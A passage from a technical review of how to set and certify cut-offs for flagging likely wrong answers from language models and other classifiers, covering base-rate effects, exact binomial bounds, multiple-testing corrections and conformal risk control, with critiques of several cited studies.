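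| Price of a missed error, in false alarms | Flag all | Flag 600 | Flag 350 | Flag 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | **107** | 103 | 85 | 40 |
| 19 | 69 | **82** | 74 | 38 |
| 9 | 18 | 53 | **59** | 36 |
| 4 | −105 | −15 | 23 | **30** |

Plotting these figures against the cut-off gives a *decision curve*. It often shows that a rough estimate of how many false alarms are as bad as one missed error is enough. Flagging 600 answers is the best of these policies for any estimate between 11.5 and 49, so two managers who say 15 and 40 would still choose the same cut-off. If they say 5 and 40, they need to settle the disagreement first, and the curve shows how much difference it makes.

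Estienne and colleagues combine the whole range into one metric by averaging the expected cost over all possible review costs. A setting, n, determines how much weight each review cost gets. At n = 1, all review costs count equally, and for open-ended questions the metric equals the error rate plus the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated risk and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). At n = 0, low review costs count for more, which suits settings where an error costs much more than a review.

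The choice of n can change which confidence score has the lowest cost. Estienne and colleagues compared three scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 455 trivia questions: the probability of its answer, its judgement of whether the answer was true, and its stated confidence. At n = 1, stated confidence was slightly the best, with a cost of 0.113, against 0.117 for the judgement and 0.121 for the probability. At n = 0 the order reversed, with costs of 0.503 for stated confidence, 0.449 for the judgement and 0.213 for the probability. Choosing n still means deciding how bad an error is, but that decision is harder to see than when the cost of an error is stated directly.

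## How the base rate of errors changes what a label means

Every label error rate so far came from a set of outputs with a particular share of errors, such as the 116 wrong answers in 1,000 used to compare costs. When errors are rarer, the same score and cut-off give a smaller share of wrong answers among trusted outputs, but a larger share of flags are false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the size of both effects.

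Write π for the base rate of errors, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. Among all outputs, a share πs is wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is correct and flagged. Dividing the flagged errors by everything flagged gives

flag precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

and the same count among trusted outputs gives

trusted error rate = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Take a detector that flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. The table applies it to 10,000 outputs in three settings.

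| Base rate of errors | Caught errors | False alarms | Missed errors | Correct and trusted | Flag precision | Trusted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 88.9% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 7,200 | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 40 | 8,820 | 14.0% | 0.45% |

If s is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged and f is the share of correct outputs that are flagged, a flag multiplies the odds of error by s/f, which is 8 here. A trusted label multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 0.22. At a 2% base rate, the odds of error start at 2 to 98. A flag raises them to 16 to 98, so a flagged output still has only about a one in seven chance of being wrong.

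A label's error rate is therefore incomplete without the base rate at which it was measured. A developer who measured a 5.3% error rate among trusted outputs in the middle setting and applied it elsewhere would understate the risk by a factor of more than three where half the outputs are wrong, and overstate it by a factor of almost twelve where 2% are wrong.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports how accurate its labels are at several base rates of cancer, rather than of model errors. The system recommends a biopsy, recommends none or refers the image to a radiologist. If 70% of images show a malignant nodule, 95% of biopsy recommendations are for malignant nodules. If 5% do, that figure drops to 29%, and the share of cancers among images labeled "no biopsy" falls from 2.1% to 0.05%.

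A high base rate of errors can also make a weak detector look better than it is. The detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) has an AUROC of only 0.69, but at one cut-off its flag precision is 85%. Three in four of the answers it scored were wrong, so flagging every answer would have given a precision of 75%. At that cut-off it flags 57% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones, so about 65% of the answers it labels as trusted are wrong. With the same two rates and a 2% base rate, its flag precision would be less than 4%.

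### One detector on three sets of dates

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked Bayes' rule on a detector that scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves to find the times of economic announcements. They could count the detector's mistakes because official records show which detections were real.

Researchers ran a detector on three sets of dates. Every date in the US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar had an announcement, and precision, the share of detections that were real, was 100%. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of dates had an announcement, and precision was 91%. On a broader set of business days, only 10.5% had one, and precision was 18%. Someone who averaged the precision on the first two sets would have expected 95.5% on the third.

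Huang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict a precision of 17.7%, but they used the sensitivity measured on the business days themselves and a false-alarm rate they had derived mathematically. From the other two sets alone, the best estimates would have been a sensitivity of about 79% and a false-alarm rate of 31% (11 false alarms on 36 Fridays without an announcement). Those estimates predict a precision of 23%, which is rough but far better than 95.5%. The Federal Reserve dates contribute nothing to the false-alarm rate because every case in that set is real.

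### HalluScan

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six ways of detecting wrong answers from four small language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets, for a total of 600 responses. The models got 93% wrong on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, 74% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions.

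For each detector, Cherif chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on one set and applied it to all three. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the six detectors. The last row is the score for flagging every response, calculated from the base rates.

| Cut-off tuned on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
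| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cut-offs from the two high-error sets fail on ARC-Challenge, where F1 is 0.06. A detector would get that score if it flagged about 160 of the 200 responses to catch all five errors. Cherif concludes that each domain needs its own cut-off, which is probably right. But F1 depends heavily on the base rate, and the seemingly good scores of 0.82 and 0.85 are lower than flagging everything would get. A search for the highest F1 could have found a cut-off that flags everything, so the tuning may also have gone wrong.

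The cut-off from ARC-Challenge fails in a more harmful way. With 93% of responses wrong, an F1 of 0.39 implies that it caught only about a quarter of the errors, and users would have seen the rest labelled as trusted.

Three of the methods tended to give correct answers higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones: semantic entropy, a language-model judge, and a check of each claim against retrieved documents. If a detector flags a larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones, s/f is below 1 and a flagged output is less likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. Cherif attributes the semantic entropy result to small models repeating the same misconception but expressing correct answers in varied ways.

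Cherif reversed these three scores before comparing the methods. Over all 600 responses, the reversed scores had AUROCs of 0.527, 0.510 and 0.454. The first two are close to chance, and the third, for the document check, would have been higher without the reversal. But reversing the document check's score helped within Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, where its AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.62.

Pooling the sets can produce this contradiction, because most of the wrong responses came from two sets and most of the correct ones from the third, ARC-Challenge. Only about one in eight of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC has both responses from the same set. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures how well a score separates ARC-Challenge responses from the others.

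The study has other limits. Its only author ran it once, on models far weaker than current ones, and marked the answers automatically. All five ARC-Challenge errors came from a single model. An accuracy of 97.5% is surprisingly high for models this small, so the marking may have missed some errors.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) shows the same problem with F1 on far more data. Itkin trained a detector of unsupported words on one dataset and tested it on another. Training on a dataset with 53% of words unsupported and testing on one with 5.6% gave an AUROC of 0.744 and an F1 of 0.185. Swapping the datasets lowered the AUROC to 0.634 but raised the F1 to 0.709. Flagging every word would have given an F1 of 0.11 in the first test and 0.69 in the second, so the detector with the higher F1 was barely better than flagging everything.

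A study of medical images gives much stronger evidence that a change in base rate alone can spoil a cut-off. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 classification tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They tuned cut-offs on data with equal numbers of each class, then sampled test sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. The tuned cut-offs were no longer the best, and the F1 of an unadjusted network changed by as much as 0.46, while AUROC stayed stable.

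The classes were medical findings, not model errors. But the sampling changed only how common each class was, whereas HalluScan's three sets also differ in topic and answer format.

### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a developer can correct calibrated risks without refitting them:

new odds of error = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Suppose the developer calibrated the risks on data where 20% of outputs were wrong. If a review costs 5% as much as an uncaught error, outputs with a risk above 5% need review.

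| New base rate | Multiply odds by | An old risk of 30% becomes | Old risk at which to start flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 63% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.082 | 3.4% | 39% |

A developer who moved to a setting where 2% of outputs are wrong, but kept the score threshold that used to mean a 5% risk, would send outputs to review when their real risk was as low as 0.4%.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026) offers this base-rate correction in a web application that predicts antibiotic resistance, where a hospital can enter its local resistance rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves any error in the log odds of the original risks unchanged, so odds that were twice as high as they should be are still twice as high afterwards.

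*Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change *prior probability shift*. The formula requires the distribution of scores to stay the same among wrong outputs and among correct outputs. Godau and colleagues defend this assumption for medical images by arguing that disease causes an image's appearance, so a tumour should look the same whether tumours are common or rare. The argument is weaker for trust labels because an error doesn't cause uncertainty the way a tumour causes a shadow, and a hard question can cause both the error and the uncertainty.

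Suppose a detector falsely flags 5% of correct answers to easy questions, where 2% of answers are wrong, and 30% of correct answers to hard questions, where 40% are wrong. With equal numbers of each, the base rate of errors is 21% and the overall false-alarm rate is 14.5%. If nine in ten questions are easy, the base rate falls to 5.8% and the false-alarm rate to 6.6%. Correcting for the new base rate but keeping the old false-alarm rate would predict more than twice as many false alarms as users would see. Keeping separate figures for easy and hard questions avoids this error, because the rates within each group haven't changed.

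When the assumption holds, the correction works well. Godau and colleagues adjusted their networks using only an estimate of each class's share, which kept the calibration error near zero even when the estimates were slightly wrong. The expected cost of the networks' decisions fell by an average of 25%. Temperature scaling alone was not enough because it can't shift the balance between classes.

Matching a model's predictions to the average risk can still lead to bad decisions. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a model that predicts death within two years to 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died in that time. At first, their triage rule sent every patient to review. After they shifted the predictions to match the death rate in a pilot group of 31 patients, the rule sent 42.5% to review, but it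 cleared 39% of the patients who died.

The sample was very small, the results varied a lot between random splits, and the same correction hardly affected a second model. Still, anyone who looked only at the number of reviews would have called the correction a success.

### Estimating the base rate

The simplest way to estimate a new base rate is to check a random sample of all outputs, both trusted and flagged, for errors. If 4 of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5%. For the detector in the first table, that interval implies a flag precision between 6% and 30% and a trusted error rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. A sample of 200 is enough to discover that the base rate is no longer 20%, but it gives only a rough error rate for each label.

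Counting flags seems cheaper, since it needs no marking. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

In the 2% setting, the detector flags 11.4% of outputs, and the formula correctly returns (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 2%. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate substantially. If the developer assumes 9% instead of 10%, the estimate rises to 3.4%, and at 11% it falls to 0.6%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare violations on a platform, where estimating a small false-alarm rate precisely requires checking many negatives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when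 sensitivity is barely higher than the false-alarm rate.

The formula can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an automated judge of customer-service agents flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the estimated base rate can't be above zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### As models improve

Better models make fewer errors, which lowers the precision of flags if the detector's performance stays the same. If the detector still flagged 80% of errors and 10% of correct outputs while the base rate of errors fell from 2% to 0.2%, the share of flagged outputs that were actually wrong would fall from 14% to 1.6%. False alarms per caught error would rise from about 6 to 62. If one missed error is as bad as 19 false alarms, the flags are worth having at a base rate of 2% but not at 0.2%.

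That calculation assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, which has to be tested. A better model may be more certain when it is right, which would lower the false-alarm rate at a fixed cut-off. To keep flag precision at 66.7% while the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%, with the detection rate unchanged.

Sensitivity can also change if training removes the errors that were easiest to detect. Imagine that 16% of a model's outputs are unstable errors, of which the detector catches 95%, and 4% are consistent errors, of which it catches 20%. Overall sensitivity is 80%. A new version makes a tenth as many unstable errors and just as many consistent ones. The base rate of errors drops from 20% to 5.6%, but sensitivity also drops, to 41%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the error rate among trusted outputs is 3.7%,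 almost three times the 1.3% that Bayes' rule would give with the old sensitivity.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

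They also found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82–0.92 on other errors. This is to be expected, because semantic entropy is based on agreement between samples. A classifier trained on the model's internal states did better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.86. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports AUROCs for answers to which two older models gave at least 95% probability. These were 0.535 and 0.516 for agreement between samples, and 0.686 and 0.732 for final-layer entropy.

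Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B without changing the weights. This isolates the effect of reasoning on how consistent errors are, which comparing models of different sizes can't do. With reasoning on, the models had fewer questions on which most of their answers were wrong. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B.

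Reasoning also reversed the meaning of one score in the 8B model. A high probability for the answer indicated a correct answer with reasoning off and an error with it on, so a cut-off set in one mode would have labelled the wrong answers as trusted in the other.

Most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found in GPT-6.2 Astra were also persistent. However, *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports that its own uncertainty score separated errors from correct answers better in larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for GPT OSS 120B. Semantic entropy improved less steadily. Persistent errors therefore seem likely to become a larger share of the errors that remain, but how much sensitivity falls depends on the score.

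A developer who replaces a model needs to measure both rates again, which takes more work when errors are rarer. Finding 100 wrong outputs by random sampling means checking about 500 outputs at a 20% base rate, 5,000 at 2% and 50,000 at 0.2%.

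## Guaranteeing an error rate from a limited sample

Marking outputs is slow, so developers usually set a cut-off using a small marked sample, called a calibration set. A simple method is to compute the error rate among trusted outputs at every cut-off and keep the loosest cut-off that meets the target. This favours cut-offs whose error rate is, by chance, lower in the sample than it would be on new outputs.

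Suppose the target error rate is 5% and the true rate at some cut-off is 6%. If the cut-off trusts 100 calibration answers, there is a 44% chance that five or fewer are wrong and it passes. Now add a looser cut-off, also with a true error rate of 6%, that trusts the same 100 answers and 100 more. The chance that at least one of the two passes is 51%. Testing more cut-offs therefore raises the chance that an unsafe one passes.

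The actual error rate can be far above the target. *Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen et al., 2024) used a small image classifier to label photographs automatically, with a target error of 5%. Using the classifier's own confidence scores, the system labelled only 2.9% of the images and got 10% of those wrong. After temperature scaling, it labelled 4.9% and got 14% of those wrong.

The procedure adds a safety margin to the observed error rate z, equal to a constant times √(z(1 − z)). But this margin doesn't grow when there are fewer examples, and it is zero when z is zero. A cut-off would therefore pass any target error rate if it labeled only three images as trusted and the model got all three right.

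### An exact bound for one cut-off

A safer rule asks how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Fix one cut-off before looking at the marked answers. Let n be the number of calibration answers it trusts and k the number of those that are wrong. If the answers are independent draws from the same source, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

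Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. Setting δ to 5% gives 95% confidence. Statisticians call the resulting limit the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*.

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying an error rate under 5% at 95% confidence requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 trusted answers are enough if all are correct. Certifying a rate under 1% requires 299 trusted answers, all correct. In the ten-answer example at the start, a cut-off of 0.25 left four trusted answers with no errors, so the upper bound on the error rate is 53%.

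Some methods use *Hoeffding's bound* instead, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. It is easier to compute but much looser at low error rates. It needs 600 error-free answers to certify an error rate of at most 5%, ten times as many as the exact bound.

### Paying for the search

The exact bound applies to a cut-off chosen in advance. If a developer tries 20 cut-offs, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be much higher than 5%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of cut-offs. Testing each of the 20 cut-offs at a δ of 0.25% keeps the chance that any of them passes wrongly to at most 5%, however much the cut-offs overlap.

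The table shows how many trusted answers a cut-off needs in order to pass at 95% confidence.

| Errors among trusted answers | 5% target, one cut-off | 5% target, 20 cut-offs | 1% target, one cut-off | 1% target, 20 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 | 473 | 818 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 | 628 | 1,009 |
| 5 | 208 | 299 | 1,049 | 1,511 |

The correction matters less in large samples. With 1,000 trusted answers and a 5% target, a cut-off tested alone can pass with up to 38 errors, and a cut-off tested as one of 20 can pass with up to 31.

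The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the target, δ and a list of cut-offs before seeing which answers are wrong.
2. Mark the calibration set, and count the trusted answers and the errors among them at each cut-off.
3. Compute the exact bound at each cut-off, using δ divided by the number of cut-offs.
4. Keep the loosest cut-off whose bound meets the target. If none does, flag everything.

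The 1,000 invented answers used earlier to illustrate recalibration had five score ranges, which give five cut-offs. The table shows the three strictest.

| Trust scores up to | Trusted | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound for one cut-off | Bound corrected for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 650 | 28 | 4.3% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 58 | 7.3% | 8.9% | 9.7% |

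With a 5% target error rate, the obvious method would label 650 answers as trusted, of which 28 (4.3%) were wrong. The certified procedure labels only 400 as trusted, because a true error rate above 5% could easily have produced as few as 28 errors in 650.

*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) explains *fixed-sequence testing*, which starts with the strictest cut-off, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. *Learn then Test* (2021), which turns the choice of a threshold into a series of statistical tests, found that fixed-sequence testing certified far more settings than Bonferroni in its experiments.

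The tests must follow an order fixed in advance. A cut-off that trusts fewer than 59 calibration answers can't pass the test for a 5% error rate, so a sequence that starts at such a cut-off ends immediately. One option is to start from several points and divide δ among them.

Another method is to choose the cut-off on one set of marked answers and test it once on a second set. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this as an alternative to the Bonferroni correction. The method needs no correction because it tests only one cut-off on the second set, but splitting the answers leaves fewer for that test.

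### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this kind of guarantee to deep learning. Their algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk* (SGR), takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target, a δ and m marked examples. It sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search:

1. Place the cut-off at the middle of the remaining range and count the errors among the examples it trusts.
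2. Compute the exact bound, dividing δ by log₂ m, rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, continue in the looser half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the stricter half.
4. After log₂ m steps, rounded up, return the last cut-off and its bound.

For 25,000 examples the search takes 15 steps, so it divides δ by 15 instead of 25,000.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 images for calibration and 25,000 for testing. They set δ to 0.1%. In top-5 scoring, a prediction is correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2%, SGR labelled 59% of ResNet-50's test predictions as trusted, and 1.9% of those were wrong. For VGG-16, an older network, it labelled 54% as trusted, and 1.8% of those were wrong. When only the first guess counted, it labelled 26% of ResNet-50's predictions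 as trusted at the same target.

They reported 38 combinations of task, network and target across three image collections, and the test error was below the bound in every one. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

Dividing δ by 15 does not fully correct for the search. The proof treats the 15 cut-offs that the search visits as fixed, but which ones it visits depends on the same marked images. A strict correction would have to cover every cut-off the search could have reached. With so many images and such a small δ, the weaker correction probably made little difference to the ImageNet results.

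The cut-off that SGR returns may also miss the target, because the printed algorithm returns the last cut-off it tested, whether or not that one passed. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the bound can be far from the target when the score ranks errors badly. A developer therefore has to check the bound before using the cut-off.

### CIC and the missing correction

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to language models. Its method, CIC, can use any uncertainty score. The main experiments used semantic entropy with ten samples per question.

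The tests covered seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters, all several generations old, at targets of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Each test used 100 random splits of the questions, with half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the results on trivia questions with the exact bound. A split failed if no cut-off passed.

| Model | Error rate on all answers | Coverage at 5% target | Failed splits at 5% target | Coverage at 10% target |
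|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 57% | 0 | 89% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67% | 0 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |

Every model already met the 20% and 25% targets on all its answers, so those targets did not test the method here. With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% target, six of the seven models failed on every split. On commonsense questions, which were harder for some models, coverage at a 10% target ranged from 13% for Vicuna-13B to 87% for Qwen2.5-14B.

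The paper's theorem and its printed algorithm don't match. The theorem requires K cut-offs to be fixed before anyone sees which answers are wrong, and each bound to use δ/K. The algorithm tries every score that occurs in the calibration set, uses the full δ each time, and keeps the loosest cut-off that passes.

Dong and Shinnou say that the guarantee is cleanest with a fixed list of cut-offs. They justify using the full δ at each cut-off by calling the procedure fixed-sequence testing, because the error rate changes almost steadily with the cut-off. But fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, and the loop in their published procedure continues. If the loop did stop there, it might label no answers as trusted, because the strictest observed score may cover only one answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 95% at 95% confidence.

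*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states that the two kinds of scan agree if and only if no cut-off passes after an earlier one has failed. Without that condition, the printed algorithm needs a correction for the search.

A correction could require only a modest number of extra answers. With ten samples, the discrete version of semantic entropy has only 39 possible values, so all the cut-offs are known in advance. Dividing δ by 39 raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% target from 59 to 130.

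The published results can't show how much the missing correction matters. Average test error was below the target in almost every case, but a 95% guarantee is about how often error exceeds the target. For Qwen2.5-7B on commonsense questions, error at the 10% target averaged 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, error exceeded 10% on about one split in eight, though some of that variation comes from the limited number of test questions.

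Average test error exceeded the 5% target in two cases where most splits had no cut-off that met it. For Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions, 86 of the 100 splits had no such cut-off, and test error in the other 14 averaged 5.5%. For Vicuna-7B on trivia, only one split had a cut-off that met the target, and its test error was 5.7%.

A limit on the chance that a cut-off passes and is unsafe does not limit the chance that a passing cut-off is unsafe, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out for a related bound. With δ at 5%, a correct procedure can pass an unsafe cut-off in five of 100 calibration samples. If only 14 of those samples produce a passing cut-off, more than a third of the passes are unsafe. A developer whose first calibration set fails should therefore be suspicious if a second one passes.

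### When a stricter cut-off raises the error rate

As the ten-answer example showed, a stricter cut-off can raise the error rate among trusted answers. The rate falls only if the newly flagged answers have a higher error rate than the trusted group as a whole. This may not be the case if the model's consistent errors have the lowest uncertainty scores.

Tightening a certified threshold to be safe can raise the error rate among trusted answers, so a certificate for one cut-off doesn't extend to stricter ones. Binary search can also miss a good cut-off, because after a failure it never tests looser ones. Fixed-sequence testing remains valid whatever the shape of the error curve, but it may stop at a temporary rise in the error rate early in the sequence and lose coverage.

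### A guarantee on average

*Conformal risk control* offers a weaker guarantee, which is that the expected error is at most the target when averaged over all the calibration samples that a developer might have drawn. The standard version works with any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. It keeps the loosest cut-off at which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

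where n is the size of the whole calibration set. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next output.

Generalized risk, which divides missed errors by all outputs, meets the condition. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, trusting scores up to 0.4 gives (28 + 1)/1,001, or 2.9%, and trusting scores up to 0.6 gives 5.9%. A 5% target would therefore allow the cut-off at 0.4. The target limits the share of all answers that are both wrong and trusted, so the error rate among trusted answers can be higher than 5%.

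If half of all calibration samples lead to a cut-off with 2% error and half to one with 8%, the average error is 5%. This meets an average guarantee of 5%, but half the developers who used the method would exceed that target. A 95% guarantee, from a procedure based on the exact bound with δ at 5%, would let at most one developer in 20 exceed it.

The second kind of guarantee better suits someone who sets a threshold once and uses it for a year. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) develops an average guarantee but says that testing each cut-off may be preferable for a fixed deployment. An average guarantee better suits a team that recalibrates often and cares about its total number of errors.

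The trusted error rate can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter, so the standard theorem doesn't cover it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that is only approximate but becomes more accurate as the sample grows. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases and proposes a correction based on *stability*, meaning how little the result changes when one example is removed.

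He first rewrites the target as a running balance. Each trusted error costs 1 − α, where α is the target, and each trusted correct answer earns α back. At a 5% target, 19 correct answers pay for one error. The method keeps the loosest cut-off at which the balance is not negative, and the expected error can exceed the target by at most

β = 2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

for targets below 50%. K is the largest number of places in the sorted list that the cut-off moves when one example is removed, and E[K] is its average over samples. If the score ranks errors well, the error rate crosses the target quickly and K is small. If the error rate stays near the target over a long range of cut-offs, removing one example can move the cut-off a long way.

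Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy. He estimated β at 0.006, so he raised the corrected method's target to 90.6%. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. Learn then Test, at 90% confidence, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. The corrected method is well supported but not fully guaranteed, because β is estimated by repeatedly resampling the calibration set, which Angelopoulos has not proved to be valid here.

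Average guarantees of this kind assume *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that choosing which outputs to trust can break exchangeability even when the original data had it. The cut-off is set using the calibration examples but not the new one, so the trusted examples are no longer exchangeable. One of their methods restores exchangeability by also using the new example's score to set the cut-off, which must then be recomputed for every new example.

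### Certifying a model that judges answers

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses these bounds for language models that grade other models' answers. The judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer is right. If its entropy is above one cut-off, it searches the web and judges again. If its entropy is then above a second cut-off, it abstains and leaves the answer to a person.

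Tests of this method used 2,000 questions from each of four sets, with half used for calibration each time. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers under a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, web search raised coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open (Google search questions) and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Average test error stayed below 20%.

These coverage figures aren't fully guaranteed, though, because the method picks the best pair of cut-offs from as many as a million without correcting for the search. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also report results with a Bonferroni correction.

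| Question set | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

The loss is largest on NQ-Open, where the judge was wrong 21% of the time even with web results, so its error was close to the limit. If a single pair of cut-offs labels 820 verdicts as trusted, an observed error of about 18% is enough to certify a rate under 20%. With a correction for a million pairs, the observed error has to be about 13%.

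Badshah and colleagues argue that Bonferroni is far too strict because neighbouring cut-offs label almost the same verdicts as trusted, and that the true certifiable coverage is much closer to the uncorrected figure. That is plausible, but the certified coverage for NQ-Open is still 5%. Choosing the pair on one part of the calibration set and testing it once on the rest would probably recover much of the difference.

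### Labelling data automatically

A company with 100,000 unlabelled images can use a model to label them all, keep the labels that seem reliable and pay people to do the rest. A statistical guarantee fits this case well because people can label a random sample of the same images for calibration, and random sampling makes that calibration set exchangeable with the remaining images.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, propose a method called Conformal Labeling. It gives each new label a p-value, which is roughly the share of wrong calibration labels that look at least as certain as the new one. A p-value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of known errors had such low uncertainty. The method then accepts the largest group of labels for which

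(number of new labels × estimated base rate of errors × highest p-value in the group) / size of the group ≤ target.

The numerator estimates how many wrong labels the group contains. Suppose about 1,000 of 10,000 new labels are wrong. A p-value limit of 0.35 would let in about 350 of them, so the group must contain at least 7,000 labels to meet a 5% error target.

With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error target, Conformal Labeling accepted 73% of one network's ImageNet labels, and 9.98% of those were wrong on average. SGR, set to 80% confidence, accepted 66%, and 7.7% of those were wrong. SGR accepted fewer labels partly because its guarantee is stronger. Conformal Labeling controls only the average error rate across runs, and an average so close to the target suggests that many individual runs, perhaps half, exceeded 10%.

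SGR did badly on a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% error target. It accepted only 1.2% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Conformal Labeling accepted 51%, of which 4.7% were wrong. SGR's low coverage suggests that its binary search often reached the strictest end without finding a cut-off that passed, and then returned the last one it tried.

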